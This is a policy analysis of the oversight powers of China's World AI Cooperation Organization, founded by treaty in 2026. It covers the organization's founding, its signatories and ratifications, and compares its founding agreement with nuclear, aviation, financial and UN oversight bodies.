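# Oversight powers of China's World AI Cooperation Organization

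## How the organization was proposed and founded

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November 2026, the Chinese government counted 38 signatories. Most are in Asia and Africa, and none of the publicly named signatories belongs to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies.

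Article 5(1) of WAICO's founding agreement provides for only two organs, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean. The Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out.

### The proposal of July 2025

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the chronology in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he spoke for the Chinese government and named Shanghai as the likely seat. More than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended the conference, including Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, and Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. Ministerial-level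 officials came from over 30 countries. The organizers also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference.

The Chinese government gave the proposed body three aims: cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, set out the official case again in June 2026. It described a platform on which countries would "deepen cooperation on innovation" and reach common prosperity. It also presented the proposal as China's response to calls from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) for help closing the gap in digital technology and AI, and as a way to "promote the inclusive development of AI".

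The same account briefly mentions governance, including multilateralism, consultation between states and the need to ensure that people use AI for good, but it doesn't mention inspecting developers or limiting what they may build. A statement of aims is weak evidence about legal powers, since governments often announce a body in general terms and settle its authority in the treaty. The account does show that China hoped to recruit states mainly by offering them access to the technology.

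### From proposal to treaty

Xi Jinping, China's president, presented the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally put the initiative to a multilateral summit. Xi hoped the organization would supply the world with "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

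Xi's list was more specific than the July aims. It extended the organization's proposed scope beyond training and technology sharing to rules and standards, which can affect how companies build and sell AI systems. He still proposed cooperation as the method, and did not propose that the organization impose rules of its own.

The Chinese government's next public step was to announce on 17 June 2026 that it was speeding up its preparations, at a State Council Information Office press conference for a white paper on global governance. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the announcement to Wang Yi, the foreign minister, who invited all parties to join. Shanghai was still the tentative choice for the headquarters, according to CGTN.

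The signing followed within a month, ten days before the first anniversary of Li's speech. Wang Yi signed for China. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended but did not sign, since only states were signing.

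According to the ministry's summary, the founding agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". That aim includes safety, but it does not establish what the organization may do when a state or company develops AI unsafely.

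Xi announced the creation of WAICO the next day, at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference. He called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same audience that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi put forward in 2023. Guterres also argued that a few countries or companies should not govern AI alone.

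SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also traces WAICO's origins to 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, identifies two of the Initiative's principles as the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a global public good under the UN framework.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, described WAICO as the first intergovernmental organization of its kind, though governments had already met elsewhere to work on AI. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an older forum of governments with ties to the OECD, the organization of mostly wealthy market economies. Unlike that forum, WAICO is based on its own treaty and is oriented towards developing countries.

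### The signatories

Eight more states signed at the end of July 2026, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows SESEC's regional grouping, which places Russia in Asia.

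| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
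| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

A 38th state had signed by early November, but neither the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement that month nor the Russian coverage repeating the figure names the state.

*Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's *Business Times*, pointed out that no G7 or European Union state was among the first 29 signatories. None of the eight states that signed later belongs to either group. The unnamed 38th signatory is unlikely to be a G7 member, because its signing would have been widely reported. India is also not among the 37 named signatories, although its longest-standing BRICS partners, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, have all signed.

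SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 states hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. It also observes that most of them have limited technological capabilities. For the oversight of advanced AI, the states' capabilities matter more than their size. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, has not signed, so any power that WAICO held over its members would not extend to those companies' home government. China has the most significant AI industry among the signatories.

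### Signing, ratifying and entry into force

Chinese official statements call the signatories "founding members", and SESEC lists them as member states. Under treaty law, however, signing alone usually does not make a state a member.

The states negotiating a treaty first adopt its text. According to the glossary of treaty terms from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, adoption generally requires the consent of the states that took part, although an international conference may adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Representatives then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, a signature shows that a government supports the text and intends to consider joining. In the meantime, the signatory does not have to carry out the treaty's terms, but it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

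Ratification is how a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. The state normally completes its domestic procedure, often a vote in parliament, and then sends a formal document to the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty's records. Some states use a procedure called acceptance, which has the same international effect. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which combines signature and ratification in one act. SESEC describes the eight late July states as "acceding", but Fudan University's account shows that they signed, so they still have to ratify.

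The WAICO treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force, which is when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. A signatory that has not ratified by then is not bound until it does.

### The legal position in December 2026

China was the first state to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the annual sessions of China's parliament, voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), approves the agreement that China's representative signed on 16 July. It attaches no reservation, meaning China did not exclude or alter any of the agreement's terms for itself.

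Three days after the vote, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented ratification as proof of China's commitment to setting up WAICO, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He said that China would work to turn it into a functioning institution, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Both remarks imply that the organization was not yet fully operating in early November.

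Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed a decree accepting the agreement, Vesti.ru reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The only remaining step was for the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, which is the depositary.

China and Russia are on record as having approved the agreement domestically, but whether it is now in force is uncertain. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it takes effect. The article gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the site may have confused the two. If the date is right for the agreement, a third state must have ratified it. No third ratification has come to light, though a signatory could have ratified without press coverage abroad.

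The state of the Council and the Secretariat is also unclear. SESEC reported in August 2026 that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In November, Guo mentioned neither a Council session nor a head of the Secretariat, but this is weak evidence that neither exists, because Guo was giving a short answer at a press briefing. Magliveras explains that the Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session, so it cannot have an elected chair until it has met.

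### Frontier AI and the question of oversight

The organization is young, so its practice is hard to judge, but its text and purposes can be examined for what they allow it to do about frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release stronger ones. A general-purpose model can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and scientific analysis.

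One concern about these models is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The consequences could cross borders, so governments have reason to want information about models that companies develop in other countries. An international organization might collect that information, judge the risk and act on what it found. It might instead give governments a place to share knowledge and align their policies, while each government supervises its own developers.

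It is unclear whether the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) oversees frontier AI or only helps states cooperate on AI. The Chinese government's language since 2025 leans towards cooperation only, but the founding agreement also commits WAICO to the global governance and safe development of AI.

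## What counts as an oversight power

Whether WAICO oversees frontier AI depends on which powers count as oversight. An oversight power is the authority to obtain information about what a state or developer does, to judge that conduct, or to impose consequences based on that judgement. International organizations hold these powers in different combinations, and many hold none.

### Five kinds of power

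Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about conduct. An organization can monitor by requiring regular reports or by making its own observations. For example, requiring governments to report every year on the large models their companies train would be monitoring, but a one-time survey of national AI laws would not.

Verification means checking a state's or developer's declarations against independent evidence. If a developer declares that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, an organization could verify this by examining the test records or by running its own tests. Checking only that the declaration is complete is not verification, because the developer is still the only source of evidence.

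Assessment means judging the risk or capability of AI systems, whether or not any rule applies to them. For example, a group of scientists might conclude that current models can help people carry out cyberattacks, without finding that anyone has broken a rule. Compliance review means judging whether a state or developer has met an obligation or standard, so it requires a rule.

Enforcement means imposing a consequence, such as suspension or a penalty, for failing to comply. An organization that only asks a state to comply is not enforcing anything, although the request may embarrass the state.

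### Why these powers are separable

Each power needs something different. Assessment needs expertise and evidence, and published research can supply the evidence. Monitoring needs a steady supply of information, which usually comes from states that have agreed to report it. Verification needs access to evidence that the reporting state or company does not control. Compliance review needs a rule, and enforcement needs a benefit the organization can withhold or a penalty it can impose.

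States can therefore agree to one power and refuse another. A government might welcome an annual scientific report on AI risks but refuse to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' models. It might also accept published findings about its conduct but insist that each state decide how to respond, in which case the organization would review compliance without enforcing it.

The powers still support each other. An organization that relies on a state's own reports will miss whatever the state leaves out, and a state can more easily contest a penalty based on unchecked evidence.

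### Activities that are not oversight

Coordination means that governments consult each other and voluntarily align their policies, with no duty to report and no outside body judging them. Governments that meet to compare their AI laws are coordinating, even if they later change those laws.

Capacity-building means training, technology access and other help that improves a state's ability to use or govern AI. It can strengthen oversight inside a country, for example by training the staff of a national regulator. The regulator then has more power over developers, but the organization that ran the training does not.

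Standard-setting means writing technical or policy norms for others to adopt. A standard can specify how developers should test a model, but writing it does not give an organization the right to find out whether they ran the test.

An organization can combine these activities with oversight by attaching conditions to its help. For example, it might offer computing equipment only to states that accept inspections of how they use it. The inspections would be an oversight power, and the founding treaty or the equipment contract would have to provide for them.

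### A test of four questions

Four questions help to identify oversight powers in a treaty or an organization's rules:

1. Must anyone supply information to the organization?
2. Can the organization check that information independently?
3. Does the organization issue a judgement on a named state, developer or AI system?
4. Does anything follow from that judgement?

A continuing duty to supply information is a sign of monitoring, and an independent check is verification. A judgement on a named party may be a compliance review if it applies a rule, or an assessment if it does not. A consequence that the organization itself imposes for non-compliance is enforcement.

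The questions apply to each function separately, since the same organization may inspect states in one field and only advise them in another. They also concern the organization's own authority. A treaty that requires each government to supervise its own developers creates oversight, but it may give the international organization no role in that oversight.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates safeguards, a system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Safeguards meet all four parts of the test.

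Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lets the agency require operating records, call for progress reports and send inspectors, who have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. These rights apply only to the agency's own projects and to other arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards.

A second treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, makes the system much wider. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation [VCDNP], 2022), and each of these states then concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Joining the IAEA is therefore a separate commitment from accepting inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities.

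The Statute also has a much weaker provision on information. Under Article VIII, each member "should" share information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". The member decides what to send, so the article creates no duty to report. Many treaties provide for an exchange of information, and their wording determines whether it amounts to monitoring.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement sets out how verification works. A country keeps accounts of the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships and loses, and reports to the IAEA. The agency then makes its own measurements and observations. For each area of the country's nuclear industry, it calculates how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

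The same agreement protects states and companies from unnecessary intrusion. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must keep commercial secrets. It can examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies. A state may object to a particular inspector, although repeated refusals go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. AI developers would probably raise similar concerns about their models, and the nuclear rules suggest that secrecy does not by itself rule out verification.

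Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. Under the model agreement, the Board may also act without proof that a state diverted material if the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials. The agency's General Conference may also suspend the membership rights of a state that persistently violates the Statute or its agreements. VCDNP counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022.

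Iran's case shows that a judgement can come long before its consequences. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but its resolution put off deciding when to report this to the Security Council and what the report would contain, according to a UK government statement (2025). The Board sent the matter to the Council only on 9 September 2026. This step needed another resolution, which passed with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

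The Security Council can impose sanctions, but they are unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran had also kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, arguing that continuing military operations made safe access impossible. In a resolution adopted before the referral, the Board of the IAEA (2026) regretted that Iran had not provided the requested information and access. The four questions identify what an organization has the authority to do, but a state may still refuse to cooperate.

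### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires a state to notify ICAO when its practices differ from an international standard. ICAO's Assembly, where all member states have a seat, added a mandatory audit programme by resolution in 1998.

A state under audit supplies information about its laws, its aviation authority and its licensing of pilots and airlines. ICAO's auditors can then visit, examine documents and interview officials. ICAO publishes a score for how fully the state has implemented the required supervision system and issues a separate warning when it finds a significant safety concern.

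ICAO cannot ground a country's aircraft because of a poor audit score. Other governments can restrict that country's flights, and the United States and the European Union each have their own system for doing so. The audits are a clear example of verification and compliance review without direct enforcement.

ICAO audits governments and leaves the inspection of airlines to them. Under a similar arrangement for frontier AI, international auditors would examine whether a national regulator has the staff and legal authority to supervise developers. This could improve national oversight even though the auditors could not test models themselves.

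### Financial evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty, and it works under a mandate its members have agreed to. Members commit to mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries examine how a government applies the rules.

The government under review sends information about its laws and their results. The evaluators visit the country to question officials and businesses, then rate how far the laws comply with each recommendation and how well the system works. FATF publishes the report, naming the country.

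FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" are under increased monitoring while they carry out an agreed plan. For countries on the "black list", FATF calls on governments to require extra checks on business with them and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures. FATF's members and their banks carry out most of these measures, but FATF decides which countries to list and asks for the response. This is a limited form of enforcement, even though FATF's recommendations are not treaty obligations.

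### Telecommunications standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies. Its members draft technical standards, called Recommendations, for things such as video compression and network equipment. A Recommendation becomes compulsory only if a government writes it into national law. Nobody has to report to ITU on whether they follow Recommendations, and ITU does not rate states on their use. Publishing these standards is therefore not an oversight power.

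ITU's authority over radio frequencies goes well beyond standard-setting. The Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, require governments to notify ITU of certain uses of the radio spectrum, and ITU checks the notices against the rules before recording them. However, it cannot fine a government that causes interference.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The full text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

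Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, where the states bound by the convention meet. This counts as monitoring because governments have a continuing duty to supply information. Developers do not have to send the Conference anything.

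The convention gives the Conference no power to inspect a country or test an AI system. Under Article 23, the parties consult each other, identify problems and make "specific recommendations" on how to interpret and apply the convention. The Conference might use this wording to comment on a particular country, but the convention has no procedure for deciding whether that country has complied. The parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

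The Conference may restrict the participation of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its basic principles. This comes close to enforcement, but the penalty is for breaching the Council's Statute, not for failing to regulate AI. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the Conference as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority, and predicts that it will track how states carry out the convention and gradually develop shared expectations.

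Most of the stronger powers belong to national bodies. Article 26 of the convention requires each party to have independent mechanisms for overseeing compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Article 16 requires national measures to identify and reduce AI risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. A national regulator could therefore inspect a developer under laws that implement the convention, while the Conference would see only the government's report.

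The convention's scope is also narrow for frontier AI. It excludes national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most capable unreleased model might therefore fall outside it.

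The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Portfolio reported that it was still the only one in September. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from member states.

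Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Georgia is the only signatory that has also publicly signed the WAICO agreement. None of the signatories has to report under the convention until it enters into force.

### The two UN bodies on AI

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two AI bodies, one to conduct scientific assessment and one to bring governments together for discussion. Both deal only with non-military AI.

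The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) instructs it to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by analysing existing research. Each year the Panel produces a summary report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", meaning it does not tell governments what to do.

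The resolution does not require states or developers to give the Panel information, so the Panel cannot demand unpublished test results, though a developer could choose to share them. The Panel may also consult outside experts. The resolution requires disclosure only from candidates for membership, who must declare their conflicts of interest.

The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. Participants discuss cooperation, share lessons and hear the Panel's annual report. Topics include safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight of AI systems. The Dialogue is coordination because having oversight on its agenda does not give it authority to oversee anyone.

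A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, provided for a more formal outcome, in which governments would negotiate a declaration on priorities for AI governance. In the adopted version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". Even the declaration would not have created a duty to report or a power to inspect.

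### Results of the test

The table applies the four questions to each function. The answers for the Council of Europe's convention describe how it would work once in force.

| Function | Must anyone supply information? | Can the body check it independently? | Does it judge a named party? | Does anything follow? | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes, states with safeguards agreements | Yes, through inspections and measurements | Yes, states | Yes, referral to the Security Council and possible loss of assistance or membership rights | Monitoring, verification, compliance review, enforcement |
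| ICAO safety audits | Yes, member states | Yes, through audits | Yes, states | Published results, but no grounding of aircraft by ICAO | Monitoring, verification, compliance review |
| FATF mutual evaluations | Yes, under a political commitment | Yes, through visits by evaluators | Yes, countries | Yes, public listing and calls for countermeasures | Monitoring, verification, compliance review, limited enforcement |
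| ITU Recommendations | No | No | No | No | Standard-setting |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, states that are parties | No | No set procedure, though recommendations are possible | No penalty for breaching its AI rules | Monitoring |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No, it analyses existing research | No | No | Assessment |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | Coordination |

Even the strongest of these bodies formally judge states. IAEA inspectors may visit a privately run plant, but the government is accountable for what they find. Private companies develop many of the leading AI models, so an international body that used the same approach would depend on governments to obtain information from those companies and correct their behaviour.

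The four questions have the same answers for the Panel and the Dialogue, although the two do different work. The questions cover a body's authority over states and developers, not its usefulness. A respected scientific report, for example, may influence governments more than an unread audit.

### Voluntary reporting under peer pressure

Some reporting is legally voluntary but hard to refuse. An organization might invite governments each year to describe their safety rules for frontier AI, then discuss the replies at a public meeting. A government that didn't reply would break no rule, but it might have to explain its silence to the others.

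FATF is a good reason to take this kind of pressure seriously. Monaco is not a FATF member, but it was working to get off the grey list in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). A test that counted only treaty obligations would miss much of FATF's power. But governments put pressure on each other at almost every diplomatic meeting, so if all such pressure counted, nearly every international forum would have oversight powers and the term would explain very little.

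One reasonable test of whether an organization monitors states or only coordinates them is what it may do when a state refuses to report. If its rules allow it to name the states that don't report, lower their ratings or withhold benefits from them, reporting is compulsory in practice and counts as monitoring. If the only consequence is disapproval from other governments, the organization is still coordinating. FATF's work counts as monitoring because it can publicly list a country and ask others to respond.

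An organization that publishes every report it receives without comment is harder to classify. Readers can work out which governments did not report, but the organization has no authority to ask why. This arrangement is closer to voluntary disclosure than to monitoring. Reporting could still become a strong custom, and the classification should change if members later agree to follow up on missing reports.

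Peer pressure is also more likely to get a government to submit a report than to make that report accurate. A government can satisfy its peers with a report that describes its laws in general terms and leaves out a serious incident at one of its companies. Unless the organization can check the report, it may not learn that anything is missing.

### A scientific report that names no developer

The UN Panel's annual report raises a different difficulty. It could conclude that the most capable models have become harder to control, without naming a model or a company. Only a few developers build such models, so informed readers might guess which ones the Panel meant. Governments might also tighten their rules because of the report.

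These effects are a reason to treat the report as a mild form of oversight. But a general finding does not establish that a particular developer acted unsafely, and no developer has to respond to it. A company can accept that the risk exists and maintain that its own model is an exception. The Panel also works from existing research, so it may know nothing about the internal tests that would show whether the company is right.

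A general report of this kind is best classed as assessment without oversight of any particular developer. It would count as oversight if it described a system precisely enough for readers to identify it, even without naming it. The organization would also have an oversight power if it could require developers to hand over unpublished test results, because it would then be obtaining information about their conduct, even if the published report named none of them.

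## What the founding agreement authorizes

The founding agreement does not expressly give WAICO any oversight power, according to the published summaries of its text. Article 2 sets out four purposes and Article 3 sets out six functions. None of the functions requires states or developers to supply information or lets WAICO check their claims, judge their conduct or penalize them. The agreement comes closest to oversight where it commits WAICO to addressing AI risks collectively, aligning governance rules and sharing best practices.

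### The evidence for the agreement's contents

Magliveras gives the most detailed summary, describing Articles 2 and 3 and discussing seven others, mainly on WAICO's organs, finances and membership. SESEC gives a shorter account of the purposes and lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The Chinese and Russian governments have each published a brief description.

Klerk.ru reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, and SESEC's source list includes a copy on Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. China's ratification decision, as printed in Beijing Daily, gives only the agreement's title. The finding that WAICO has no express oversight power is based on summaries, not the full text, so a provision they omit could change it.

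Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), which reports an announcement by the office of Russia's deputy prime minister, lists three main functions: more consistent technical standards, interoperable products and an open-source ecosystem. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an intergovernmental communications body of former Soviet states, lists the same three in the same order. The notice came out a day after the Russian announcement and may repeat it, so it adds little confirmation. Neither of these short summaries mentions capacity-building, which Magliveras and SESEC both report.

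### The purposes in Article 2

According to Magliveras, WAICO's four purposes are to:

- develop and apply AI in a human-centric way and make it available to all;
- expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
- narrow the AI divide by making the technology and related services easier to obtain;
- address AI's risks, challenges and impacts collectively, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

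Most of this concerns access to AI. Only the last purpose mentions risk.

The commitment to a non-discriminatory environment could in principle give a member grounds for complaint. A government that couldn't buy advanced chips from another member might argue that the seller's export rules discriminated against it. In a similar trade dispute, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can decide whether the seller's government broke a rule. Magliveras reports no such procedure in WAICO. The government could raise its complaint at a meeting but would have no evident way to get a ruling.

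China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses a stronger verb than Magliveras does. In its summary, the ministry says WAICO aims to "ensure" the healthy and orderly development of AI. It did not mention any means of achieving this aim, although the verb might seem to imply authority over developers.

### Why a purpose is not a power

Treaties often deal with an organization's purpose separately from its powers. The purpose is the result it works towards, while a power lets it do something that affects others, such as requiring a report from a government.

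For example, one of WIPO's objectives under Article 3 of its founding convention is to promote the protection of intellectual property throughout the world. Article 4 lists what WIPO does to attain its objectives, including promoting measures to improve protection and harmonize national laws. A country that ignores patents works against WIPO's objective, but the objective does not entitle WIPO to inspect that country's patent office or fine its government. Governments that wanted binding rulings on intellectual property disputes obtained them through a WTO agreement in 1994.

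The IAEA's Statute lists the agency's functions in one article and its inspectors' rights in another. WAICO's reported functions don't include anything like safeguards, and none of the summaries of its founding agreement describes an article that grants rights of access.

Under the general rules for interpreting treaties, a reader considers a treaty's object and purpose along with its wording, so WAICO's safety purpose could support a broader reading of an unclear function. Purposes can also restrict an organization. Article 9 of WAICO's agreement allows outside contributions only if they do not distort or restrict its purposes and functions. Neither effect gives WAICO a general right to do whatever would make AI safer.

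### The functions in Article 3

Article 3 gives WAICO these functions, in Magliveras's summary:

1. Build a platform that matches supply and demand among member states.
2. Strengthen international cooperation on AI capacity-building.
3. Align and coordinate AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards; build policy consensus; promote interoperability; and share best practices.
4. Strengthen scientific and technological cooperation, and encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem.
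5. Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process.
6. Cooperate with other international organizations.

The platform would help members find technology and customers. For example, a government might look for a crop-forecasting system and find one offered by a research institute in another member state. Dmitry Grigorenko, the Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that taking part in WAICO would help promote Russian products in foreign markets. A government that uses the platform has to describe what it needs, but it does so to find a supplier. WAICO could decide to verify suppliers' claims before listing them, but the platform's reported function does not require this.

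Capacity-building is the first of SESEC's three priorities. It includes training, joint research, technological cooperation and policy exchanges. The day after the signing, China announced some help of this kind, including 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). It also promised 30 countries access to an AI-powered weather warning system. These are China's own pledges, not WAICO programmes, but WAICO could organize similar ones. A programme might ask participants to report how they used the training. Those reports would concern the programme's results, and a country could avoid them by not taking part.

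The open-source function could make some AI models easier to examine. Open source in AI usually means that a developer lets anyone download and run a model. WAICO's staff could then test the model without asking permission, as any university could. They would not gain access to the developer's internal test results, unreleased models or models offered only as an online service. Open release can also weaken later control, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

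Converging with the UN process would not give WAICO inspection or enforcement powers, because the UN Panel and Dialogue have none. Magliveras sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. SESEC describes this part of WAICO's work as supporting the UN and implementing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. If governments later gave a UN body the power to oversee AI, this function might justify WAICO in supporting that body's work, but the power would still belong to the UN.

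The compact also includes activities that WAICO's functions leave out. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces four of the compact's commitments. Two, on compatible approaches to governance and on capacity-building, closely resemble functions in Article 3. Article 3 has no clear counterpart to the other two, which are to assess the future directions and implications of AI and to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. The UN gave the assessments to its Scientific Panel. Human oversight here means that people supervise AI systems, which does not require a role for an international body.

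Cooperation with other organizations is similarly limited and would not give WAICO their powers. WAICO could exchange research with ITU or invite it to meetings. According to SESEC, the Council may also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. Observers can share information that WAICO would otherwise lack, but they choose what to share.

### Addressing AI risks collectively

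The safety purpose in Article 2 is broad enough to cover loss of control and other dangers from frontier AI. The word "collectively" in the article suggests that members should act together. They might pay for joint safety research, rehearse their response to an emergency, or warn each other about a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. They could do all of this without accepting inspections, but inspections would serve the same purpose, so Article 2 does not settle whether WAICO may carry them out.

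None of the six reported functions in Article 3 mentions risk, though an oversight function would naturally belong there. Members who want WAICO to work on frontier risks would have to rely on more general functions, probably scientific cooperation or the alignment of governance rules. These would allow a good deal of useful work but give WAICO no right to a developer's information.

Chinese leaders addressed risk more directly at the World AI Conference than Article 3 does. In a speech reprinted by BRICS Africa Channel, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". He said that oversight of AI must be precise and effective, and that governments must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control. The conference's Chair's Statement urged leading companies to develop AI prudently and deploy frontier models safely. In a passage about terrorists and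 organized criminals, it also called for global mechanisms for crisis management and emergency response.

None of these passages assigns the work to WAICO. The statement describes the organization mainly as a way to close the AI divide and help developing countries use and govern the technology. This suggests that China did not see WAICO as the body that would do the monitoring Xi called for. The evidence is indirect, since leaders can call for monitoring in a speech without deciding who will do it.

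### Aligning governance rules

Governance rules can directly affect what developers do. If WAICO's members agreed that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and each then changed its law, companies in all of those countries would have to run the tests. WAICO would have influenced the rule, but each government would still decide whether to adopt it and how to enforce it.

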